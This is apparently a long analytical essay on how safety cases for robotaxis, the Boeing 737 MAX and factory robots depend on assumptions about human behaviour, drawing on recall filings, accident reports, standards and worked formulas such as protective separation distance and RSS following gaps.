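Zoox had already filed a recall about the opposite error, braking for a danger that wasn't there. In the recall's chronology, Zoox describes two April 2024 crashes of test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another test car and moved across from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both riders had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024).

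The cars' own actions contributed to these crashes more directly than in the other cases. But the record doesn't show a policy-induced shift, because nothing indicates that the riders had changed their behaviour in response to the cars before the braking began. They seem to have expected the cars to keep moving. A safety analysis that checks only whether people stay inside their prediction regions could miss this problem, because a motorcyclist can be exactly where the software expects, a few metres behind, when the car stops for no reason.

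The San Francisco crash also shows why Uber worried about false alarms. A company can reduce needless braking by making its software slower to react, but the car may then brake too late for a real pedestrian. Evidence that a repair works should therefore cover both errors. Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024, and NHTSA accepted the company's data on hard braking. In its published summary, the agency doesn't discuss whether the updated cars became more likely to brake too late.

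NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the investigation, found that the software had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox's chronology describes only two of these collisions. One of the four was not reportable under the agency's crash-reporting order.

Cruise had the same problem as Zoox. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking may lead to a rear-end collision with "a close-following road user".

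### An officer out of sight

In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its software after a crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the company's filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer signalled to a robotaxi to stop on 8 May, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline in less detail. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

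If this account is right, the software treated the officer's instruction as if it applied only while the officer was visible. Uber's software made a similar mistake when it discarded the pedestrian's past positions. Waymo's software had a category for hand signals, and the other driver apparently did nothing unusual and may have been following the same officer's directions. The crash therefore seems to have happened because the software wrongly predicted that the way was clear, and nothing suggests that the robotaxi changed the other driver's behaviour. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, but the published accounts don't describe what the update changed.

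In another Waymo crash, in Santa Monica in January 2026, a robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) relays Waymo's claim that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Waymo's account omits whether the software had allowed for hidden children near a school, which an investigator would also want to know. It is too early to classify the crash because the federal investigations are still open.

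### What the public learned, and when

Uber's engineers must have known how their software treated pedestrians outside crossings, since they designed it. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of such limitations. The operator's duties were to watch the road, keep her hands and feet ready and take over in an emergency. She could not have learned from that list that the car was especially likely to misjudge someone crossing mid-block. Even when the software detected the emergency and held back its braking, it did not alert her for one second.

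The filings on Cruise and Zoox don't establish who knew that the software assumed cars in a turn lane would turn. Someone may have chosen that assumption, or a predictor may have learned it from recordings, in which case the company might not have known about it until the crash. An auditor can't find a learned assumption by interviewing the designers, and would do better to search the logs for confident predictions that turned out to be wrong, including the many that did no harm.

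The regulator learned of the crashes quickly, within a day for Cruise's and five days for Zoox's 2025 crash, but the public explanation took longer. The dates below come from the companies' filings and NHTSA's summary, except Waymo's, which are from AutoSpies and The Straits Times.

| Crash | Update complete | Recall filed | Days from crash to filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 3 June 2022 | 6 July 2022 | 29 August 2022 | 87 |
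| Zoox, first motorcycle crash, 24 April 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 13 March 2025 | 323 |
| Zoox, 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 23 |
| Waymo, 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 195 |

Each company had finished updating its cars before it filed, so the filings disclosed weaknesses that people on the road had already been exposed to and that the companies considered fixed.

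Some of the delay came from disagreement over whether a misprediction is a defect. Zoox argued that its hard braking was not a defect because the situations were rare and the harm minor, but it filed after NHTSA disagreed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says that NHTSA suggested a recall notice to inform the public. Every predictor is sometimes wrong, and a recall for each error would be useless, so the companies have a point. A reasonable test would be whether the error recurs in a situation that somebody can describe. Zoox's 2025 filing meets that test by specifying the creeping car and the 40 mph limit. Cruise's form, by contrast, lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported", although its narrative explains a good deal.

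The recall system also relies on companies warning vehicle owners. Cruise and Zoox owned their whole fleets, so both reported in their filings that there were no owners or dealers to notify. The filings were posted on a public website, but these rules did not require the companies to write to passengers, city officials or people who live beside a fast road. Most drivers could do little with such a warning, but a police force could brief its officers, and an insurer could ask whether other vehicles use the same software.

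A company's claim to have fixed a fault needs checking against later incidents, and local organisations can help with this. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then move off while its lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the road. Waymo reported that it had fixed the software in November, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after that. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

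None of these recall reports is as informative as the NTSB's investigation, which gave a second-by-second account of the software's classifications and predictions. One reason may be that US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, so companies have less to fear from being candid. But that report took twenty months to reach the public, and fully investigating every misprediction would be impractical.

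### Why a low crash rate doesn't settle the matter

The companies can reply that their cars crash less often than people do. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also claimed that its cars had one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This figure is the company's own, not official or peer-reviewed, and it depends on which human drivers and roads Waymo used for comparison. If correct, it would be strong evidence that the software has prevented many injuries, but the software could still rely on a false assumption about school buses.

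A crash rate records only crashes, so a robotaxi that passes a school bus while a child is crossing, and happens to miss the child, adds nothing to it. The rate also averages over all the driving, most of which is uneventful. Cruise reported one crash with a speeding car in a turn lane in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, but presumably few of those turns involved such a car. If only one did, the software failed every time it met the situation. Judging the prediction requires knowing how many turns involved such a car, and the filing doesn't give that number.

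The crash rate can be written as a sum over the situations a car meets:

$$R = \sum_s f_s\, c_s$$

Here $f_s$ is how often situation $s$ arises per mile, and $c_s$ is the chance that the car crashes when it does. Suppose a fleet meets a car creeping out of a driveway once every 100,000 miles and crashes in one of every ten such encounters. This situation then causes one crash per million miles. If all other situations add one more, the fleet's total is two per million miles. If human drivers in the same city have four, the fleet crashes half as often.

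Now the company expands to a city where such encounters are five times as common. Crashes at driveways rise to five per million miles, bringing the total to six. If human drivers there still have four crashes per million miles, the same software's crash rate has gone from half the human rate to one and a half times it.

An update can have a similar effect even if the fleet stays in the first city. If it raises the chance of a crash at a driveway from one in ten to three in ten, the city's rate doubles to four. An update may also change $f_s$, because other people respond to how the car drives. For instance, if a fleet starts to brake more gently, drivers might pull out in front of it more often. This would be a true policy-induced shift, and no one could have predicted it from the old rate.

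Both problems appear in Waymo's record. Government Technology reported that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The school-bus recall covers software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). Waymo therefore drove those 100 million miles before any of the recalled software was on the road.

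In April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane during extreme weather. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the software recognised the water and slowed down but went in anyway. The error did not involve other road users, but it shows that an error rate from drier conditions is a poor guide to safety in a place with flash floods. The same problem can arise within a familiar city when the cars start using a new type of road. Motor1 reports at least 13 incidents in which Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

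A large fleet can at least measure its new crash rate fairly soon. To rule out a rate of one crash per million miles with 95% confidence, a company needs about three million miles without such a crash, all on the same software and in similar conditions. Waymo, which provides more than half a million trips a week, can probably drive that far within weeks. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver in a city where the software has such a record, the crash rate is better evidence than any list of assumptions. A fleet of 80 cars, like Cruise's in 2022, would need much longer, and the company might update the software again before the cars had driven enough miles.

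## The Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots that passed certification

Like the hospital robot, one of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner's automatic functions relied on an assumption about how people would respond to it. Boeing assumed that if the function pushed the aircraft's nose down by mistake, the pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The 2022 crowd planner instead relies on people not responding to the robot's path. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, approved the 737 MAX's design in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

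### One sensor and a repeated push

Boeing called the function the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the new engines tend to raise the nose further. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

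According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave a reading above a threshold. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the push with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. If the reading was still high after they did this, as it could be with a faulty sensor, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

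MCAS also became much more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds. The most it could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees, according to the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024).

### Where the four seconds came from

A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification. Its findings are in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a fault, often allowing one second to recognise it and three to react. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to treat these test instructions as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. MCAS turned the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

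$$0.27 \times 4 = 1.08 \text{ degrees},$$

which was not expected to cause the pilots difficulty. If nobody intervened, a full push of 2.5 degrees would take just over nine seconds.

The panel found no studies supporting the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time goes back decades, to when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even for events they expected. Yet manufacturers could assume one second for recognition without justifying it, and had to justify only a shorter time.

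Boeing gave the NTSB four of the assumptions behind its assessment. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with normal use of the controls, and that this would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve any heavy force on the controls, for example by re-trimming, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

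Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots could feel the force on the control column and see the trim wheel turn. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots faced none of the other alarms it would set off. Their reactions were therefore recorded in easier conditions than a real sensor failure would create. Calibrating the hospital robot on film of a corridor with no robot has a similar flaw. Test pilots also usually know which fault is coming, unlike a crew on a routine flight.

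### How the assumption set the required reliability

Boeing classified an unwanted nose-down push from MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines how rare a failure must be. Under draft guidance that some manufacturers use and the FAA commonly accepts, a major failure may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one, which could destroy the aircraft, at most once in a billion.

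A simplified calculation shows how much this classification demanded of the pilots. Let $q$ be the share of unwanted activations from which the crew fails to recover. If activations occur at the highest rate allowed for a major failure, crashes stay within the catastrophic limit only if

$$10^{-5} \times q \le 10^{-9}, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le 10^{-4}.$$

Crews would have to recover at least 9,999 times out of 10,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 independent simulator trials in which the crew recovered every time. The required recovery rate would be lower if the sensor failed less often, but the NTSB describes three flights on which the fault occurred, and two of them crashed.

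Boeing also missed the problem in its analysis of combined failures. It considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. It had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised this reasoning because it left out the effects of a single false reading. A single sensor fault is much more likely than two at once, so it needs its own analysis even if the outcome is no worse.

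### Three flights with the same fault

The fault first appeared on the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, with a different crew. They countered several nose-down pushes before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, but the problem came back almost at once when he reconnected it. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about airspeed, altitude and control-feel alerts. The NTSB doesn't mention whether he also reported the repeated pushes, which would have been the best warning for the next crew.

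On the next flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS pushed again. In a later six-minute period, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered these pushes, but not fully for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

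Boeing had judged several unwanted activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each. If $a$ is the movement from each push and $u_i$ is the crew's correction after push $i$, the remaining error after $n$ pushes is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a-u_i).$$

The error is zero if the crew corrects every push completely. But if they leave 0.3 degrees uncorrected each time, the stabiliser is 3 degrees out of position after ten pushes, which is worse than one full push that nobody corrects.

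On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor wrongly read 59 degrees higher than the right, and several alerts again came on together. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct about three seconds after it stopped. That was about 12 seconds after the push began, three times the assumed delay. At the rate given above, the stabiliser had moved about 2.4 degrees by then, compared with the 1.1 degrees in the safety assessment.

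The flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew then used the cutout switches, which was part of the correct procedure. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. Trimming by hand takes more force at high speed, and according to the FAA the engines had stayed at take-off power. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

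These crews could not have read about MCAS in the aircraft's standard operating manual. Boeing had described MCAS in a draft but removed the description in early 2016, around the time it expanded the system's function. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no formal process for getting pilots, trainers and certification staff to agree to the removal. The FAA board that assessed training needs was therefore not fully aware of MCAS.

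On 7 November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the repeated pushes and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The second crash happened four months later. The NTSB's report doesn't establish what the Ethiopian crew knew about the directive, but their flight suggests that a written warning is a weak safeguard when people have seconds to act on it and the machine has already made the task harder.

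### Information that nobody put together

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel concluded Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, however, found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing had spread the information across many documents and briefed separate groups. Boeing recorded important assumptions in internal sheets and sent the FAA only a summary of the hazard analysis. A manufacturer can therefore disclose many correct facts without any outsider understanding how they fit together.

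The safety documents also fell behind the design. The panel found that Boeing last updated the MCAS safety assessment for version C of the software requirements, before version D extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft with version E. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing decided on the low-speed change, and the hazard classification stayed the same. But the panel found no documented safety analysis of the later software.

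The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed from the previous model. The rules for modified aircraft required Boeing to assess what it changed and what those changes affected, and the sensors fell into neither category. Yet MCAS allowed a fault in an unchanged sensor to move the tail. A robot maker could make the same mistake by reusing an approved camera for a new function.

Staffing made it harder for the FAA to check Boeing's work. The FAA had authorised a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people to approve parts of the design on its behalf, while the FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then passed it to the Boeing unit. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

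### The recommendations of 2019

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that the agency had "found a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and pilots' actual experience. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It recommended that Boeing reassess how all possible alerts on the MAX affect pilots' reactions, and that manufacturers of other airliners do the same wherever they had assumed an immediate and correct response. It also wanted the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions, then require manufacturers to use them and document the results. Together, these recommendations would require manufacturers to review one type of assumption.

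Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review went further and recommended testing the assumptions with experiments in which pilots do not behave as expected, for example by failing to restore the trim. Such experiments are useful because evidence that most people respond correctly doesn't show what happens to those who don't. They also wanted the FAA to give more attention to failures that manufacturers call "major" only because they expect the crew to intervene.

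Boeing had other remedies besides gathering better evidence about pilots. The panel noted that the company could have compared several sensors or limited the movement more strictly. Boeing went against its own design instructions by relying on pilots as the main safeguard before trying to remove the hazard.

### The 2020 Act and what the FAA has issued

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 directs the FAA to require manufacturers of airliners to submit safety-critical information. The FAA describes five categories:

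- systems that can affect the aircraft's control, flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew
- the autopilot and automatic throttle, including how they can fail
- failures or conditions that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- poor handling that would break FAA rules if software didn't correct it
- safety assessments of the systems above and of any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

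MCAS would have fallen into the first category, and the handling problem it was meant to correct into the fourth. The Act also directs the FAA to require that manufacturers modifying an airliner consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes, and give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind the assessment.

In January 2024, the FAA proposed a rule to carry out Section 105. Manufacturers would have to send the information to the FAA itself, not to company staff acting on the agency's behalf. The information would be due at least six months before the requested certification date or within a year of applying, whichever came first. After that, manufacturers would have three business days to report any discovery or design change that could affect a compliance finding or a "certification assumption", including an assumption about human factors or training.

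Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to report the increase from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees promptly. The four-second assumption is a harder case because it didn't change. A complete safety assessment would have had to include it, but the deadline for reporting new information would apply only once somebody at Boeing found evidence against it. For aircraft already in service, manufacturers would have to submit only information they already have but haven't disclosed. The FAA says this isn't meant to make them re-evaluate approved designs, so an old assumption could remain unexamined. The proposal also wouldn't require anyone to pass the information on from the regulator to pilots.

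A second rule, the FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), took effect on 3 November 2025. It bars people from knowingly leaving material facts out of the records it covers, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken assumption that a manufacturer sincerely believes. In the same document, published in September 2025, nearly five years after the Act, the FAA still referred to the disclosure rule as a proposed rulemaking.

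### How far the precedent applies to robots

Aviation is unusually well suited to reviewing assumptions. One regulator has access to the design and can ground a model, as the FAA did three days after the second crash. There are few types of airliner, so a thorough review of one covers many flights. Robots have many more designs and are used in many more settings, and European and United Nations rules place separate duties on makers of robots and automated vehicles. If 24 engineers were too few to oversee Boeing properly, a robot regulator could hardly examine every product in similar depth.

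Pilots are also trained and licensed, so a manufacturer can tell them about a function and an airline can practise the response with them, but the assumption about how they would react was still wrong. A hospital can't train every visitor, so a robot maker has even less reason to rely on a stranger doing the right thing within a fixed time. It would be better to design the robot to stay safe even if they don't.

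Assumptions about how people behave are easier to test for robots than for aircraft. An assumption about how pilots respond to a sensor fault is tested in real conditions only when a sensor fails, which is rare and may be fatal. A hospital robot meets people on nearly every trip, and most surprises are harmless. Its deployer can therefore collect evidence about people's reactions within weeks, if somebody records the encounters and compares them with the assumption. For robots, a duty to keep measuring these reactions would probably achieve more than an aviation-style review before approval.

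The recommendation most worth copying from this precedent is to validate assumptions about human responses with every relevant alarm and distraction present. Setting a standard reaction time instead would save manufacturers work, but it could repeat the problem with the four-second assumption, because each manufacturer could cite the official number without checking whether it was true of the people around its machine.

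## Standards that fix how people are assumed to move

Some standards for robots and vehicles deliberately include assumptions about people, unlike the test-pilot guidance behind Boeing's four-second figure. Designers who follow these standards assume a limit on how fast a person can move and keep the machine far enough away to stop in time, whereas the 2022 crowd planner predicts where the person will go. The designers don't need the no-influence assumption, because the person can react to the machine in any way within that limit. But the guarantee then depends on the limit, which someone has to choose.

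### Stopping a factory robot before a person arrives

In factories this method is called speed and separation monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helped to draft the rules for it, describes it as preventing contact between a moving robot and an operator by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance. Separate observer systems in the work cell watch for people, rather than the robot itself, according to NIST's guidance on the method, *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016).

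The rules are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is mainly for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a work cell. Until recently the details were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions and finds that the 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporates the specification. The distance formula is now in an annex that integrators have to follow.

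The formula gives the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out,

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are allowances for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

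Suppose the person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot moves towards the person at speed $v_r$. If the robot takes a time $T_r$ to react and a further $T_s$ to stop, the distance before allowances is

$$v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s.$$

Take a robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and then needs 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the distance is

$$1.6 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 \text{ m}.$$

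For a person jogging at 2.5 m/s, the safe distance is $1.25 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.55$ m. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same calculation but splits the reaction time between the sensor and the control system, which helps an auditor see which is slow.

If the integrator sets the distance at 1.1 m, a person who jogs straight at the arm reaches it after about a third of a second, while it is still moving at about 0.4 m/s. Allowances of 45 cm or more would prevent this collision, but they are meant to cover outstretched arms and measurement errors, and a running person may also be reaching out. Even if every assumption holds, the formula only ensures that the robot has stopped by the time the person arrives, so the person can still walk into it.

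If a person's speed isn't measured, the value to use is 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). This value comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a machine to place safeguards, given how fast people approach. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reports that industrial systems typically don't measure the person's speed. Instead, they divide the floor into a green zone where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow zone where it slows and a red zone where it stops. Most such zones therefore depend on an assumption about walking speed.

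### What a faster assumed speed costs

An integrator could simply assume that everybody runs. To see the price, it helps to turn the formula round, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does, and ask how fast the robot may move when a person is at distance $S$. If the robot brakes at $a_s$, the answer is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(S - C)} - a_s T_r - v_h,$$

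where $C$ now stands for all uncertainty in the sensing. The arm in the example brakes at 2.5 m/s². With $C$ set to zero and a person 1.1 m away, it may move at 1 m/s if the integrator assumes walking and at only 0.69 m/s if the integrator assumes jogging. The factory loses almost a third of the robot's speed at that distance, all day, even if nobody ever jogs.

A robot that stops faster needs less room, and the room it needs depends less on how fast people are assumed to move. *Proximity Perception* gives the example of an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops within 100 ms and 50 mm. The distance before allowances is 0.236 m. Assuming that people move at 2.5 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s adds only 9 cm, compared with 45 cm for the arm that stops more slowly. The increase is smaller because a person has only about a tenth of a second to move before this arm stops.

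An auditor could use simple arithmetic to spot a possible error in these figures. A robot that slows steadily from 5 m/s to a standstill in 100 ms travels 250 mm, not 50 mm, which would raise the distance to about 0.44 m. Unless the arm does nearly all its braking at the start, one of the figures is too optimistic.

Better tracking also lets a robot keep working closer to people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that continuously measure a person's position and calculate everywhere the person could reach before the robot stops, so the robot can keep working with somebody only about 0.2 m away.

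*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) instead fits the zones to where people go. A laser scanner stops the robot when an operator enters the inner field. Beyond that field, the robot's allowed speed rises linearly with the operator's distance, up to the edge of an outer warning field. A camera records where operators spend their time, and the system uses a map of this data to propose new settings, which it compares with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space.

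The recordings show where operators walked under the old zones. If the robot moves differently under the new zones, operators may walk elsewhere, which is another policy-induced shift. This shift should do less harm here than it did to the crowd planner. As long as the inner field is still as large as the formula requires, the robot stops for anybody who approaches no faster than the speed limit, so the factory loses only some time or space if the recordings are outdated.

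### Reading the assumed speed from the handbook

The 2025 edition also requires integrators to tell users more. Hartmann and colleagues report that the rules on the instruction handbook have grown from 10 subsections to 23. In 2011 the handbook only had to state that the robot was suitable for collaboration. It must now give response times and settings for the safety functions and, for speed and separation monitoring, the number of people and the stopping distances.

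Their comparison doesn't list the assumed human speed among the required items. A factory can often work it out, however, if the integrator also provides the separation distance and the allowances:

$$v_h = \frac{S_p - \text{allowances} - v_r T_r - S_s}{T_r + T_s}.$$

For the arm above, with no allowances, this gives $(1.1 - 0.1 - 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6$ m/s. A safety officer can check this by timing people walking down the aisle next to the robot. Few assumptions behind robot safety certificates are this easy to check, and this one would be easier still if the handbook stated the number.

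None of this applies directly to the hospital, because Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public and applications on mobile platforms. The maker of a delivery robot can use the formula, but would need to justify using the assumed speed of 1.6 m/s as well. Factory operators are adults who know the robot is there and can be told not to run, whereas a four-year-old in the hospital's entrance hall may not know about the robot and has had no such instruction.

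### From no influence to influence within limits

The two approaches make different demands on the world. Let $x$ be the robot's path and $y$ the person's. Under the no-influence assumption, the probability distribution of $y$ is the same for every $x$. With a speed limit, the assumption is instead that

$$\text{for every } x, \text{ the person's speed towards the robot is at most } v_h.$$

A speed limit allows the person to stop, swerve or turn round to look, even in response to the robot. The visitor who stopped in the corridor ended up far outside the prediction region, but someone standing still is within any speed limit. The designers also need no calibration data, so there is no recorded footage that might differ from what happens in the corridor.

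People will sometimes move towards the robot faster than the 1.6 m/s limit. If this happens in a share $\eta$ of encounters, the argument still covers at least a share $1-\eta$ of them. The robot's influence on people matters only if it increases $\eta$, for example by startling them into running. This makes auditing easier, because an auditor can count how often people exceed the limit instead of comparing two distributions of paths.

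The drawback is that designers have to leave space for everything a person could do within the limit, including things that hardly anyone does. This is practical for a factory arm because it stops in half a second, during which a walker covers 0.8 m. If the hospital robot allowed for 1.6 m/s over its whole two-second prediction, each visitor would need a circle of radius 3.2 m, wider than the corridor, and the freezing robot problem would return.

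This difficulty is much greater for cars. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. A driver who kept that far from everything that might get in the way could never join a busy road, so designers of self-driving cars have to assume more about how other people will move.

### A following distance for self-driving cars

The best-known set of such assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the duty of care in negligence law and try to express mathematically what a reasonable driver may expect of others. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, but don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves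 into it.

One of their arguments against relying on simulation also applies to the crowd planner. A simulator that gives the right accident rate for one way of driving may give the wrong rate for another, because it may not reproduce how human drivers react when new software does something odd.

RSS also does not require a careful car to leave other road users unaffected. A car held to that requirement could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody behind had to adjust, and in most places it would block traffic. RSS therefore assumes that the car will influence people, and relies on their responses staying within reasonable limits.

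For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{ahead}}} \right]_+$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, which is the self-driving one, and $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
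- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- $a_{\text{own}}$ is the least it will brake afterwards.
- $a_{\text{ahead}}$ is the most the front car is assumed to brake.
- The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it responds, even if it was speeding up at the time. The third is its braking distance. The last is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which the rear car can also use.

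Let both cars travel at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car's own braking is 4 m/s² and the assumed braking ahead is 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 = 40.4 \text{ m}.$$

If the designers assume the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², the last term falls from 25 m to 20 m and the gap rises to 45.4 m.

The proof works by induction. Whenever the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the car begins to respond, and the formula ensures that the car has enough room until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formally verified versions of the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

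Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof fails and there may be an accident. Suppose a self-driving car keeps a gap of 40.4 m, which assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but that car brakes at 10 m/s². The front car stops after 20 m, so the self-driving car has 60.4 m in which to stop. It needs 65.4 m, so it hits the front car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

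That collision happens only if the rear car accelerates for the whole half-second before it responds and then brakes no harder than 4 m/s². If it had held its speed during that half-second, it would have needed 60 m to stop and just avoided the collision. Caution in one assumption can therefore make up for error in another. An auditor shouldn't rely on this, because a designer who wants shorter gaps will look for extra caution to remove.

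### Paying for a wider limit

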